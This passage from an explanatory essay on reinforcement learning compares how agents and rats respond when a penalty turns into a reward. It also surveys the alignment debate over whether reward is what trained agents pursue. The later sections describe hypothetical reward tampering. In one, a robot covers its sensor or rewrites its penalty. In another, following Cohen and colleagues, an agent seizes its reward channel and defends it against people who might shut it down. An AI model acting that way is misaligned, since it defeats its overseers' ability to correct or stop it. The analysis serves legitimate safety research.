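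The agents in this experiment had to learn the new weights from rewards. Suppose the delivery robot also learned its weight this way after crushing flowers began to give +10. If it moved the weight by a tenth of the error at each crossing, it would need five crossings before it switched routes. The Q-learner also needed five, but this robot could make its crossings at any flower bed. Learning the weight from rewards would also undo the operator's reversal if the sensor were still on. Each crossing would move the weight back towards −10, and after nine crossings the robot would return to the long route.

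### Reward Bases

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a simpler scheme to explain how animals' preferences change with hunger or thirst. The learner keeps one cached value for each type of reward and adds them up using its current weights:

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

Vᵢ(x) is the discounted total of reward type i that the learner expects from state x, and mᵢ is the current weight on that type. The learner updates each cached value using that value's own prediction error, by the usual rule. It does not predict which state comes next. A robot with one cached value for crushed flowers and another for deliveries would store the same numbers as the table above, and reversing the sign of the flower weight would again send it across the flower bed.

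Such a robot would pass a revaluation test without planning, so passing doesn't prove that an agent has a model of what its actions lead to. The agent may only have stored the relevant type of reward separately.

Millidge and colleagues simulated an experiment in which salt-deprived rats approached a lever that had signalled unpleasantly salty water. Over 100 trials, their agent learned to associate one cue with salt, weighted −1, and another with juice, weighted 1. They then changed the salt weight to 0.5, and the value of the salt cue became positive before the agent had received any more salt. An ordinary learner still gave the cue a negative value. The researchers chose 0.5 because it matched the rats' behaviour, so the simulation shows that changing the weight can reverse the cue's value, but it does not predict the size of the reversal.

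In a second simulation, an agent had to find one of three objects in a room of 36 squares. The target gave a reward of 5 and the others −1, and the target changed from time to time. Reward Bases adapted quickly, and about as well as the successor representation, an older relative of successor features that predicts visits to individual states. Both did better than an ordinary learner but needed some retraining after each switch. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the estimates were inaccurate because the agent had limited experience. Another possible cause is that the cached values, like successor features, depend on the old behaviour.

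Reward Bases stored 108 numbers for this task, while the successor representation needed 1,296. But Reward Bases requires the designer to choose the types of reward in advance. If flower beds and steep kerbs share one type, no set of weights can make the robot seek the beds and avoid the kerbs.

The evidence that brains work this way is preliminary. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey and found that the responses of 7 depended on whether the monkey expected juice or banana, as well as on how much it valued the reward.

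The weights are inputs to the model, but Millidge and colleagues suggest that an animal could set each one according to the gap between a quantity's ideal and present levels. A robot could use the same rule. If it had been penalized for charging when its battery was too full, the weight on that penalty would change sign once the battery ran low. The robot would then seek the charger without any change to its cached values or any action by an operator.

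### Putting a price on penalties

Safe reinforcement learning often separates penalties from rewards by calling them costs and setting a limit b on the expected total. The agent should then earn as much reward as it can within that limit. Lagrangian methods combine the two aims in one expression:

reward − λ × (cost − b)

Training adjusts the policy to raise this quantity. It also raises the multiplier λ, the penalty per unit of cost, when costs exceed the limit and lowers it when they are under the limit, but never below 0.

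Suppose the operator allows an average of 0.1 flower bed crossings per trip. The long route is better when 6 − λ is less than 4, which means λ is above 2. Let λ start at 0. After each trip, the algorithm subtracts 0.1 from the number of crossings on that trip and adds half the result to λ. If the robot always takes the better route for the current λ, it crosses on its first five trips, and λ rises by 0.45 each time, to 2.25. The robot then goes around the bed, and λ falls by 0.05 per trip until crossing is the better route again. In the long run, the robot crosses on one trip in ten and λ stays near 2, well below the designer's original penalty of 10.

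Because λ cannot become negative, this training can at most make the robot indifferent to crushing the flowers. With λ at 0, it would cross them only because the delivery reward is 2 higher on the short route.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost predictor and a cost critic to DreamerV3. One version plans at decision time by simulating many action sequences, excluding those whose predicted cost reaches the limit, and ranking the rest by predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost. If too few sequences pass, it minimises predicted cost instead. Another version uses λ only when training its actor on simulated experience, so changing λ does not affect its behaviour until the actor has been trained with the new value.

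If the operator overrode the rule and set λ to −10, the planning version would still avoid the flower bed. The crossing would score 16, but the planner would already have rejected it for exceeding the limit of 0.1. To make the robot cross, the operator would also have to raise the limit. With the limit in place, this robot is close to a strict penalty-avoider, since it would not cross even for a delivery reward of 20. Because the designer specifies costs separately from rewards, adding a constant to every reward would not change what the robot avoids.

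Huang and colleagues tested their agents on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. On five tasks with camera input, the version with a trained actor earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier model-based agent that also uses a multiplier, and incurred 94.3% less in penalties. Model-free agents, including a Lagrangian version of PPO, could reduce their penalties in simpler tasks but struggled to earn much reward. Because a model-free agent has no world model to practise in, it needs new experience in the environment before a change in the penalty weight affects its policy.

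### Asking for a low return

In upside-down reinforcement learning, the operator can request a bad result directly. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues train a network that takes the state, a desired return and a number of steps, and outputs an action. During training, the program treats the return each episode produced as the one requested. A trip across the flower bed becomes an example of how to get −4 in two steps, and a trip around it becomes an example of how to get 4.

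When the agent acts, the program subtracts each reward from the desired return. A robot asked for a return of −4 crosses the bed and receives −10, which leaves −4 − (−10) = 6 to obtain, and it earns that 6 by making the delivery. A robot asked for a return of 4 that strays onto the bed has 14 left to obtain, which it can't earn on any route. Srivastava and colleagues cap the desired return during evaluation to prevent such impossible requests.

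The network contains both behaviours, and the requested return determines which one it produces. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal version as a family of policies, one for each requested return. But a request for −4 specifies only the total return, not the penalty. If the robot had also got −4 by damaging parcels, it would choose between crushing flowers and damaging parcels according to how often each had led to −4 in its records. A request for −10 in one step would single out the crossing, but Srivastava and colleagues trained their agents only on stretches that ran to the end of an episode.

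They also kept only the best episodes for training, and warn that the agents might not reliably follow requests for low returns. A robot whose records no longer included any crossings could not learn from those records how to get a return of −4.

Recorded data from other agents can fill this gap. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on recordings of games and simulated robots. The returns they requested and the returns the network achieved were highly correlated in every task, and matched almost perfectly in the game Pong and two of the locomotion tasks.

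In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) found that the requested return controlled the achieved return much less precisely. They requested seven returns spread over most of the range in the training data, and rescaled them so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 100. Decision Transformer's average error ranged from 7 to 37 points across locomotion tasks and from 20 to 184 across Atari games. Errors of this size are compatible with a high correlation between requested and achieved returns, but the two studies' results conflict for Pong, where Tanaka and colleagues measured an average error of 20 points.

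In the most relevant failure, Decision Transformer earned far more than requested at every target on one set of recordings of a simulated four-legged robot. Tanaka and colleagues found that the network gave most of its weight to the state and very little to the requested return. Their modified network reduced the average errors to between 2 and 36 points in locomotion and between 10 and 41 in Atari. A delivery robot with the original design might well take the long route even when its operator requested a return of −4.

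*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) concludes that the method needs a nearly deterministic environment and a requested return that occurs in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that training does not constrain a policy's behaviour when the requested return is far above any in its data. The same applies to returns far below any in the data, so asking the robot for −100 could produce almost any behaviour.

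*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analyses a different problem, caused by chance. Suppose the sensor fails to detect one crossing in ten. The only recorded trips with a return of 6 are those undetected crossings, so a robot asked for 6 crosses every time and averages −3. An observer might conclude that the robot was pursuing the penalty, when it was only imitating trips that had escaped it. The paper proves that, for returns that occur in the data, an agent can reliably meet a request only if selecting the recorded episodes that meet it leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. In the paper's gambling test, where a safe option always gave a reward of 1, a return-conditioned agent averaged −0.02 at best, while a standard value-based method earned the full 1.

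*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) is more favourable. It attributes such failures to a mismatch between the result the agent imitates and the objective researchers use to judge it. When the two match, imitating successes improves the policy, though sometimes too cautiously.

### Being set to pursue a penalty, and learning to

An operator can make several of these agents seek a penalty, but training with the original penalty would not normally lead them to do so. That training keeps a learned feature weight near −10 and a cost multiplier at 0 or above. Return-conditioned training, however, teaches the robot how to get a return of −4 as well as 4 if the records contain both. The robot still pursues −4 only when given −4 as its target, and designers normally set high targets.

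The table below shows what would make a robot that has learned from the original penalty cross the bed for the sake of the penalty or the crushed flowers. For a return-conditioned policy, obeying a request for the low return counts as pursuit. "No" in the last column means that someone could make the change without new trips, not that training would cause it.

| Agent | What stores the penalty or its effects | What must change | New real experience needed? |
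|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | One cached value per action, mixed with other rewards | The reward for crossing, then the cached values | Yes |
| Policy gradient, including GRPO | Action tendencies only | The reward for crossing, then the tendencies | Yes |
| Actor-critic, including PPO | Action tendencies, and the critic's values while penalties continue | The reward for crossing, then both networks | Yes |
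| MuZero | Reward predictor, cached values and policy prior | The sign of predicted penalties; also the values or prior if they keep the search away | No, if the search reaches the penalty; otherwise more training, possibly on old recordings |
| PlaNet | Reward predictor | The sign of predicted penalties | No, within its planning horizon |
| Dreamer | Reward predictor, critic and actor | The sign of predicted penalties, then the actor | No, but it needs training in imagination |
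| Successor features | A weight, separate from the predicted features | The sign of the weight | No, if a stored policy leads to the bed |
| Reward Bases | A cached value for that type of reward, and its weight | The sign of the weight | No, if the cached values include the crossing |
| Lagrangian PPO | Cost estimates, the multiplier and action tendencies | The multiplier, to below 0, then the policy | Yes |
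| SafeDreamer, planning version | Cost predictor, cost critic, multiplier and limit | The multiplier, to below 0, and the limit | No, if the planner considers the crossing |
| SafeDreamer, trained actor | Cost predictor, cost critic, multiplier and actor | The cost term in training, from a penalty to a bonus, then the actor | No, but it needs training in imagination |
| Return-conditioned policy | Learned links between returns and actions | The requested return | No, if the records include crossings and the policy follows the request |

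## Animals that come to want what used to punish them

A rat's body can turn a penalty into a reward overnight, much as an operator can by changing a weight from −10 to +10. Rats normally find very salty water disgusting, but a rat that is short of sodium drinks it eagerly. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this change to test whether a cue for something unpleasant can become attractive before the animal has had a chance to learn that the thing is now pleasant.

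### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge fitted 12 rats with tubes that squirted liquid directly into the mouth. From time to time, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, followed by a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. The rats could do nothing to prevent it. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

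The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, before the rats had tasted strong salt in this state, the researchers presented the levers again without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and gnawing it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although pressing had never had any effect.

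The sugar lever became no more attractive, and the rats still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them keen on levers in general. Robinson and Berridge concede that experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive, but that would not explain why only the salt lever became more attractive.

Over 80% of the rats also licked their lips or paws at the salt lever, as rats do when something tastes good. When the researchers brought back the salt later that day, the rats showed 40 times as many of these positive reactions as on any previous day, and less than half as many signs of disgust. Tasting the salt did not make the lever more attractive. Five days later, with their sodium restored, the rats had lost much of their interest in the lever and partly went back to avoiding it. They had not tasted the strong solution since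 the day they liked it, so a value based on their latest experience should have kept the lever attractive.

In 21 other rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity. When rats with a salt appetite saw the salt lever, Fos in one part of the nucleus accumbens was 1,700% above the level in untreated rats. Fos was also more than 450% higher in the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine, and the appetite alone caused no significant rise there. Fos appeared to rise in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region often linked to planning, but the change was not statistically significant.

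### What the rats could not have remembered

A learner with a single cached value for the lever could not have behaved like this. The injection would not have changed that value, so the rat would still have avoided the lever the next time it appeared. Showing the lever without salt could raise the value towards 0 but never past it. The value could become positive only if the rat tasted the salt and liked it.

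Planning alone would not have been enough either. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that planners usually take the value of an outcome from memory. A rat might predict that the lever leads to salt but remember salt only as disgusting. A planner like MuZero would fail in the same way if its reward predictor had been trained only on the rat's earlier tastes of salt.

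Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats predicted the taste itself, separately from how unpleasant it had been, and combined this prediction with the present state of their bodies. In its simplest form, the calculation is

value of lever = P(salt follows lever) × worth(salt, bodily state)

The rats had learned the probability in training, but the worth must come from something that can estimate it correctly for a bodily state they have never been in.

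Dayan and Berridge call this model-based Pavlovian evaluation. "Pavlovian" means that the cue triggers the response regardless of what the response achieves, as when the rats gnawed the metal lever and gained nothing by it. The model may be very simple. Pavlov suggested that a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory processing as the outcome it predicts. If so, the lever could become appealing along with the salt, without the rat searching through possible futures. Rats can still revalue a salt cue after surgeons have removed their neocortex, which also counts against elaborate planning.

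Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already put the body's contribution into an equation. They begin with the usual learned value, r + γV(s′), and add a positive number κ that stands for the current bodily state. The equation has two versions:

multiplicative: κr + γV(s′)

additive: r + log κ + γV(s′)

If the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and both versions give the ordinary learned value. An appetite raises κ and satiety lowers it. Only the additive version can turn salt from bad to good, because multiplying by a positive number can make salt more or less bad but can't change the sign of its value. If r is −1.3 and no other reward follows, the additive version gives −0.61 when κ is 2 and +0.31 when κ is 5.

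A negative κ in the multiplicative version would also change the sign, but it would reverse the ranking of salt solutions, making the most disgusting one the most attractive. Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Adding the same amount to every solution's value preserves the ranking.

They applied the additive version to an earlier experiment in which tones rather than levers signaled the tastes. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, at first fired strongly only at the tone for sugar. Once the rats had a salt appetite, the neurons fired at least as strongly at the tone for salt, again before the rats had tasted salt in that state. Rats can't approach a tone as they can a lever, so the change in firing was not a by-product of approaching the cue.

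Dayan and Berridge note that the equation describes how much the value changes but not how the brain changes it. The equation also assumes that each cue gets the right κ. The salt appetite has to raise the salt lever's value without changing the sugar lever's, so something must keep track of which taste each lever predicts. A full model of the world could do that, but so could the separate cached values of Reward Bases. The experiment therefore rules out a single cached value but does not show that the rats looked ahead.

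### Whether the rats were pursuing a penalty

For these rats, the penalised event was the taste of strong salt, and the penalty signal was whatever internal signal taught them to avoid the lever. The injections changed the sign of the signal that the event would produce, but not the event itself.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models this by giving a standard reinforcement learner a drive that tracks how far the body is from its ideal state. Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10, a squirt of salt adds 4, and the reward is how much closer the squirt brings the body to the ideal. The same rule then gives a reward of −4 to a rat that starts at 10, because the salt takes it to 14, and +4 to a rat that starts at 4, because the salt takes it to 8.

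Recordings of dopamine neurons are consistent with this. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports that a salty solution lowered these neurons' activity below baseline in six rats with normal sodium. When the same rats were short of sodium, the solution raised the activity far above baseline, and higher than sugar did. Blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not alter the rats' appetite for salt, so the dopamine neurons seem to reflect the switch without causing it, at least through that area. Verharen and colleagues conclude that the switch must arise in other areas.

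The rats stayed away from the salt lever during training, when it reliably brought disgust, and approached it once salt would taste good. They were therefore not pursuing negative reward for its own sake, since a rat that did would have approached the lever during training and lost interest later. They were more like a delivery robot that starts to cross the flower bed because crushing flowers now brings +10, except that the rats responded before they had received any of the new reward. They also differed from the MuZero robot whose operator reversed the sign of its predictions, because that robot drove into a penalty that was still −10, whereas the rats approached a cue for something they would actually enjoy.

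Addiction may be a closer example of pursuing a penalty. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the brain systems behind the switch could make people want a drug even when they know it will be unpleasant. The salt experiment doesn't demonstrate this, because the rats came to like the salt as well as want it. Zhang and colleagues report that amphetamine strengthened the response of ventral pallidum neurons to a cue without any relearning, but that cue predicted sugar, which the rats had always liked.

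### Rats that had to taste first

In other experiments, rats failed to make this kind of switch. Steven Byrnes compares the two sets of results in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. In the classic study by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although a rat that remembered what the lever had delivered, and understood that sugar water is good for thirst, should have favoured the lever. Rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the training, with no lever present, did favour it. Dickinson and Balleine call this experience incentive learning.

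The same thing happens with hunger. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 study in which Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. Making them hungry did not increase their pressing unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Even looking for food may depend on such experience. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) reports that rat pups deprived of food did not look for it unless they had eaten while deprived before.

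An experiment that Dickinson and Nicholas published in 1983 suggests that salt is no exception to the need for incentive learning when a rat has to act, even though running out of sodium can kill an animal before it has time to learn. In Byrnes's simplified description, one group of rats pressed a lever for salt water and got plain water for free, while the other group pressed for plain water and got salt water for free. The experimenters then induced a salt appetite and tested the rats with neither kind of water available. The appetite affected how much the rats pressed, but both groups pressed the same amount, whether or not pressing had ever produced salt. Being hungry for salt in a place where salt used to appear seems to have made the rats generally more active, and this included pressing the lever.

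Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory of competing systems offers one explanation. A rat's planning system might assign sugar water its new, higher value, but this estimate is uncertain because the bodily state is new. The habit system still uses the old value and doesn't register any uncertainty, so it keeps control until the rat has tasted the drink. Dayan and Berridge add that a Pavlovian prediction may be less uncertain, because it involves no estimate of what an action will achieve.

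Byrnes prefers to distinguish two kinds of learned prediction. The first is a general estimate of how well things are going, similar to the critic in an actor-critic learner. The second, which he calls visceral predictions, anticipates particular bodily events such as a salty taste. Visceral predictions go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where inborn circuits combine them with information about the body's state. One circuit would in effect contain the rule "if sodium is low and salt is about to arrive, this is good". A rat could follow this rule the first time it ran short of sodium because it wouldn't have to learn it.

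On this account, the experiments differ because visceral predictions fade quickly with delay and distraction. The Dead Sea lever stayed out for 8 seconds, and the salt arrived the moment it withdrew. Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and push open a flap. At the lever, their expectation of drinking was too weak to reach the inborn circuits. They could rely only on the general estimate, which had never been trained on sugar water and thirst together.

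The best evidence for this is how rats used the flap. Balleine noticed in 1992 that rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever but rarely opened the flap. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Opening the flap, the action closest to the food, had adjusted at once to the change in hunger, but pressing the lever had not. The smell of food at the flap could explain this, but a 1995 experiment again found that prior tasting mattered more for actions further from the outcome. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon and felt nausea only when he could see the fruit.

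Byrnes is not sure that an inborn rule is needed to explain the Dead Sea result. The rats may have occasionally been slightly short of sodium while growing up, and their ordinary feed was probably a little salty, so they could have learned a general estimate that salt is good at such times. Something similar seems to have happened in a version of the thirst experiment that used very dilute sugar water, where rats switched to the right action without any special experience. Dickinson and Balleine's explanation is that the drink tasted like water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. If salt worked in the same way, the Dead Sea rats did have a relevant memory, and the case against remembered values would be much weaker. Byrnes thinks this explanation is less likely than the inborn rule but worth testing.

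### Changing how bad a shock is

The rats in the salt experiment could not escape the taste. When an animal can act to prevent a penalty, a revaluation test shows whether the action depends on how bad the penalty currently is. Dickinson's dual-system account of goal-directed actions and habits also applies to such avoidance. A rat may press a lever to prevent a shock it dislikes, or out of a habit like the actor-critic's learned preference for jumping.

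Avoidance in rats can be goal-directed. *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance* (2014) studied rats that pressed a lever to avoid shocks, with each press also producing a safety signal. The same researchers had already shown that giving rats shocks under morphine, with the lever absent, could change the shock's value. This time they gave the rats the safety signal under morphine. In a later test without the drug, the rats pressed more for the signal. Their pressing therefore depended partly on the signal's current value to them, so they were pressing to get the signal as well as to avoid shocks.

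Longer training can make avoidance harder to stop. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* (2020), rats learned to avoid a shock that followed a tone. The researchers then played the tone without shocks while preventing the rats from avoiding. Afterwards, 75% of the rats with 20 days of training went back to avoiding, compared with 37% of those with 8 days. The rats with more training were also more anxious and slower to learn that the tone had become safe, so many of them may have avoided because they still expected the shock, rather than out of habit.

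Experimenters can reduce that problem with people by telling them that the danger has gone. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) describes a test that Claire Gillan and colleagues developed for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Participants wear an electrode on each wrist and learn to prevent shocks to the left or right wrist by responding with the corresponding foot. The experimenter then disconnects one electrode. Participants who still respond to the warning for that wrist count as acting from habit. *Threat reversal learning and avoidance habits in generalised anxiety disorder* (2022) describes a version for people with that disorder, in which the researchers also told participants that they no longer needed to respond.

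After three trials with each warning, Gillan's patients did as well as healthy volunteers. After another 30 trials, they responded more often than the volunteers to the warning for the disconnected electrode, which suggests that they formed avoidance habits faster. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), which summarises these results, reports that extra training did not produce avoidance habits in its own experiments, whether the threat was a shock or a loud noise. *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance of goal-directed and habitual behaviours in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2015) found no difference between OCD patients and others in habitual learning about losing money, though it used a different task without overtraining.

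In the largest of these tests, reported in *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, Sallie, Casero and colleagues (2025) had people press keys to prevent a scream or the scrape of metal on slate, then turned one of the sounds down to 15% of its volume. The 443 participants in the analysis still responded more to the warning for the quieter sound than to a cue that had always meant silence. Those who persisted more tended to report stronger urges to respond, but the correlation was only 0.28. Some of this persistence could be goal-directed, because even a quiet scream may be worth pressing a key to avoid.

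A response that continues after its outcome has lost all value isn't necessarily a habit. Dayan and Berridge suggest that with long training, an animal's expectation may become less specific, changing from a particular food to something like "tasty food". If that particular food then became worthless, the animal would keep working because it still expected something tasty. Dayan and Berridge were mainly discussing rewards, but the same could happen with penalties. A person who keeps responding after the experimenter has disconnected the electrode may no longer expect a shock on the left wrist but still expect something bad.

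## Whether predicting reward makes reward the goal

MuZero avoids the flower bed because its model outputs −10 for the crossing. This seems to make MuZero averse to the penalty signal itself, in a way that a learner with only action tendencies can't be. Alignment researchers have argued about both claims since 2022, when Alex Turner published the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

### Turner's argument

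Turner's first premise is that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "lift the slice". His second premise is that reward does not create thoughts about reward. If the person had already been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", that thought would grow stronger too, and enough repetitions could produce someone who cares about reward for its own sake. Turner concludes that a trained agent need not value reward, and that the most direct way to start valuing it is to already be acting for its sake.

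He gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The robot may later work out that the button changes its network. If the robot pressed the button itself, that would strengthen its tendency to press it again, but nothing in the robot's past has given it a reason to want that.

The argument also applies to penalties. The computations that the −10 weakens, such as a tendency to head for open ground, don't have to be about the −10. But if a robot already predicted penalties and used the predictions to choose its route, each successful detour would strengthen that way of choosing.

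Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. The equivalent for penalties would be a robot that would rather crush flowers and go unpunished than leave them intact and be punished. Because the definition is based on an agent's choices, an agent can fit it without representing reward or searching for it.

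One objection is that convergence proofs seem to show that a learner must end up maximising reward. Turner replies that if the proofs applied to people, everyone would eventually travel to the far side of the world for a highly rewarding drug there. The proofs, like Watkins and Dayan's for Q-learning, assume far more exploration than real agents carry out.

Another objection is that training selects agents for high reward. Turner answers that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their aim. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours reaching red things just as much as getting reward. But if training favours both equally, it doesn't ensure that the agent has learned to value reaching red things instead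 of reward.

Turner also expects an agent to protect the other values it already has. A robot that cares about clean floors can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into one that cares about the button, so it leaves the button alone. But he grants that capable agents will probably value reward to some degree, and that training on many unrelated tasks might favour thoughts about reward because reward is one of the few things the tasks share.

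In September 2023 he wrote in an added note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. He later explained that the note describes what he had analysed, and that he thinks the lesson applies more widely. In 2025 he conceded that language models may have thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen those thoughts.

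### Agents that plan

The writer Gwern objects that the essay treats planning agents as an awkward exception, although people plan and advanced AI systems will too. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, uses a neural network to evaluate positions and a tree search to look ahead. Gwern calls the network a cache for the search. With enough search, the tree approaches the complete game, the true results at its end points replace the network's estimates, and the program picks whichever move wins. Because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin, such programs give up pieces or territory to make a win safer when ahead, and take large risks when behind.

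Turner replies that AlphaZero as a whole does not optimise reward. Its search relies on a learned evaluator, which could give high scores to things that accompanied reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. He notes that the program was still very strong without the search. He agrees that reward would be the target of a system that got most of its power from searching directly on an explicit reward criterion. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. It weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

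The same program can pass this test with some settings and fail it with others. MuZero depends on search when it runs 800 simulations but not when it runs one. PlaNet, which has no value function, comes closest to Turner's exception, and Dreamer's actor is furthest from it.

Gwern's examples show that search can overrule a rule of thumb like "capture pieces". They don't show that AlphaZero pursues the +1 reward rather than the win, because the program works out the result from the rules, and no move brings +1 without a win. The claim that longer search removes errors also depends on those rules. MuZero has to learn its rewards, so a longer search only brings it closer to the best plan according to its model.

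Seth Herd, who has studied dopamine and decision-making in the brain, thinks that reward is the target of capable agents in general. He distinguishes between agents that act from habit, agents that predict what their actions will lead to, and agents that first pick a desirable future and then plan how to reach it. In his view, Turner's argument covers only habits, and no very capable agent will act only from habit.

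Many people say they would refuse a machine that gave them a lifetime of perfect simulated experiences, which is an obvious difficulty for Herd's view. He answers that people do optimise for reward, but badly. When they imagine entering the machine, they picture their family's grief so vividly that it outweighs the promised pleasure. He thinks a more rational person would be more likely to enter.

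But someone inside the machine would never experience that grief. If the grief counts against entering, the person is judging the future by how it seems now, not by how much reward it would deliver later. Herd's example therefore suggests that an agent can use predicted reward to choose and still turn down the option that would deliver the most reward.

Other critics of Turner argue that a capable policy will have a concept of reward anyway, because it will know how machine learning works and how its developers trained it. Turner accepts this but replies that thinking about reward is different from valuing it for its own sake. One critic responds that if reward becomes important to an agent as a means, it could plausibly become an end as well, because the distinction between means and ends is blurred in people. Another points out that if the agent happens to find a way to tamper with its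 reward, training will strongly reinforce what it did. These arguments concern what might happen in training, and they apply to model-free agents as much as to planners.

### What the predictor tracks

Knowing that a planner ranks possible futures by predicted reward doesn't tell us which features of those futures raise or lower their rank. In the delivery robot's training, crushed flowers and the −10 penalty always came together, so a predictor that had learned "−10 if flowers are crushed" would have made the same predictions as one that had learned "−10 if the penalty is delivered".

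In Case B, where the flowers are there but the sensor is off, only the robot with the second predictor drives across. The difference between the predictors matters even more if the robot can interfere with the penalty. In the table below, the sensor is on, and the robot loses 1 point if it either covers the sensor or reaches the program behind it and changes −10 to +10.

| Plan | Score if the predictor tracks crushed flowers | Score if it tracks the delivered signal |
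|---|---|---|
| Long route | 4 | 4 |
| Short route | −4 | −4 |
| Cover the sensor, then take the short route | −5 | 5 |
| Change the penalty to +10, then take the short route | −5 | 15 |

Both robots choose whatever they predict will bring the most reward. The first leaves the sensor alone and avoids the flowers, but the second turns the penalty into a reward itself and then seeks out flower beds.

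The learning rule favours the second predictor whenever the data can tell the two apart. Its target is the reward the robot received, so if the sensor misses a crossing, a predictor that tracks flowers is wrong by 10, and training shifts it towards tracking the signal. Nothing shifts it back, because the training data doesn't record crushed flowers as such. But a robot with the first predictor rarely collects data that tells the two apart, because it stays off the flower beds.

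Steven Byrnes makes a similar point about agents that use a learned value function to judge plans. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they know how it works. Taking it would produce a large reward and change their values, but they decide using the values they have beforehand. Some people also alter their own rewards. A person with an alcohol problem may take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, to set up a penalty that protects a goal.

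Byrnes expects agents to want conspicuous things that have tended to come just before reward. An agent rewarded whenever someone presses a red button on the wall will probably want the button pressed, and may try to seize it. It won't necessarily want to open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, though if it did so once, it would want to do it again. In an online exchange with Byrnes, a commenter called this balance delicate, because a simple agent might be satisfied with videos of the button, and a slightly cleverer one might care about the wire instead. Byrnes replied that videos would soon lose their appeal because no reward follows them, and that understanding the wire doesn't make an agent care about it.

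Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, is less hopeful. It considers an agent trained to produce a sensory signal meant to show that there is an apricot on a plate. The designers intended there to be only one effective way to produce the signal, but a sufficiently capable agent would find others, such as taking control of the channel that carries it. The page assumes that the agent wants the signal, but the training data don't settle whether it does.

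### Why an agent might test the sensor

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would not leave this question open. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box just as well as the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera sees.

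The argument rests on five assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands that information can be worth paying for.
3. It doesn't consider the box hypothesis vastly more plausible than the camera hypothesis from the start.
4. Testing the two is cheap.
5. An agent that wanted to secure control of its reward against human resistance could succeed.

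The agent can then hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and protect that control against every possible threat, including people who might switch the agent off. More protection always makes the reward slightly more certain, so the agent would never have a reason to stop adding it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* concludes that such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy and leave none for growing food.

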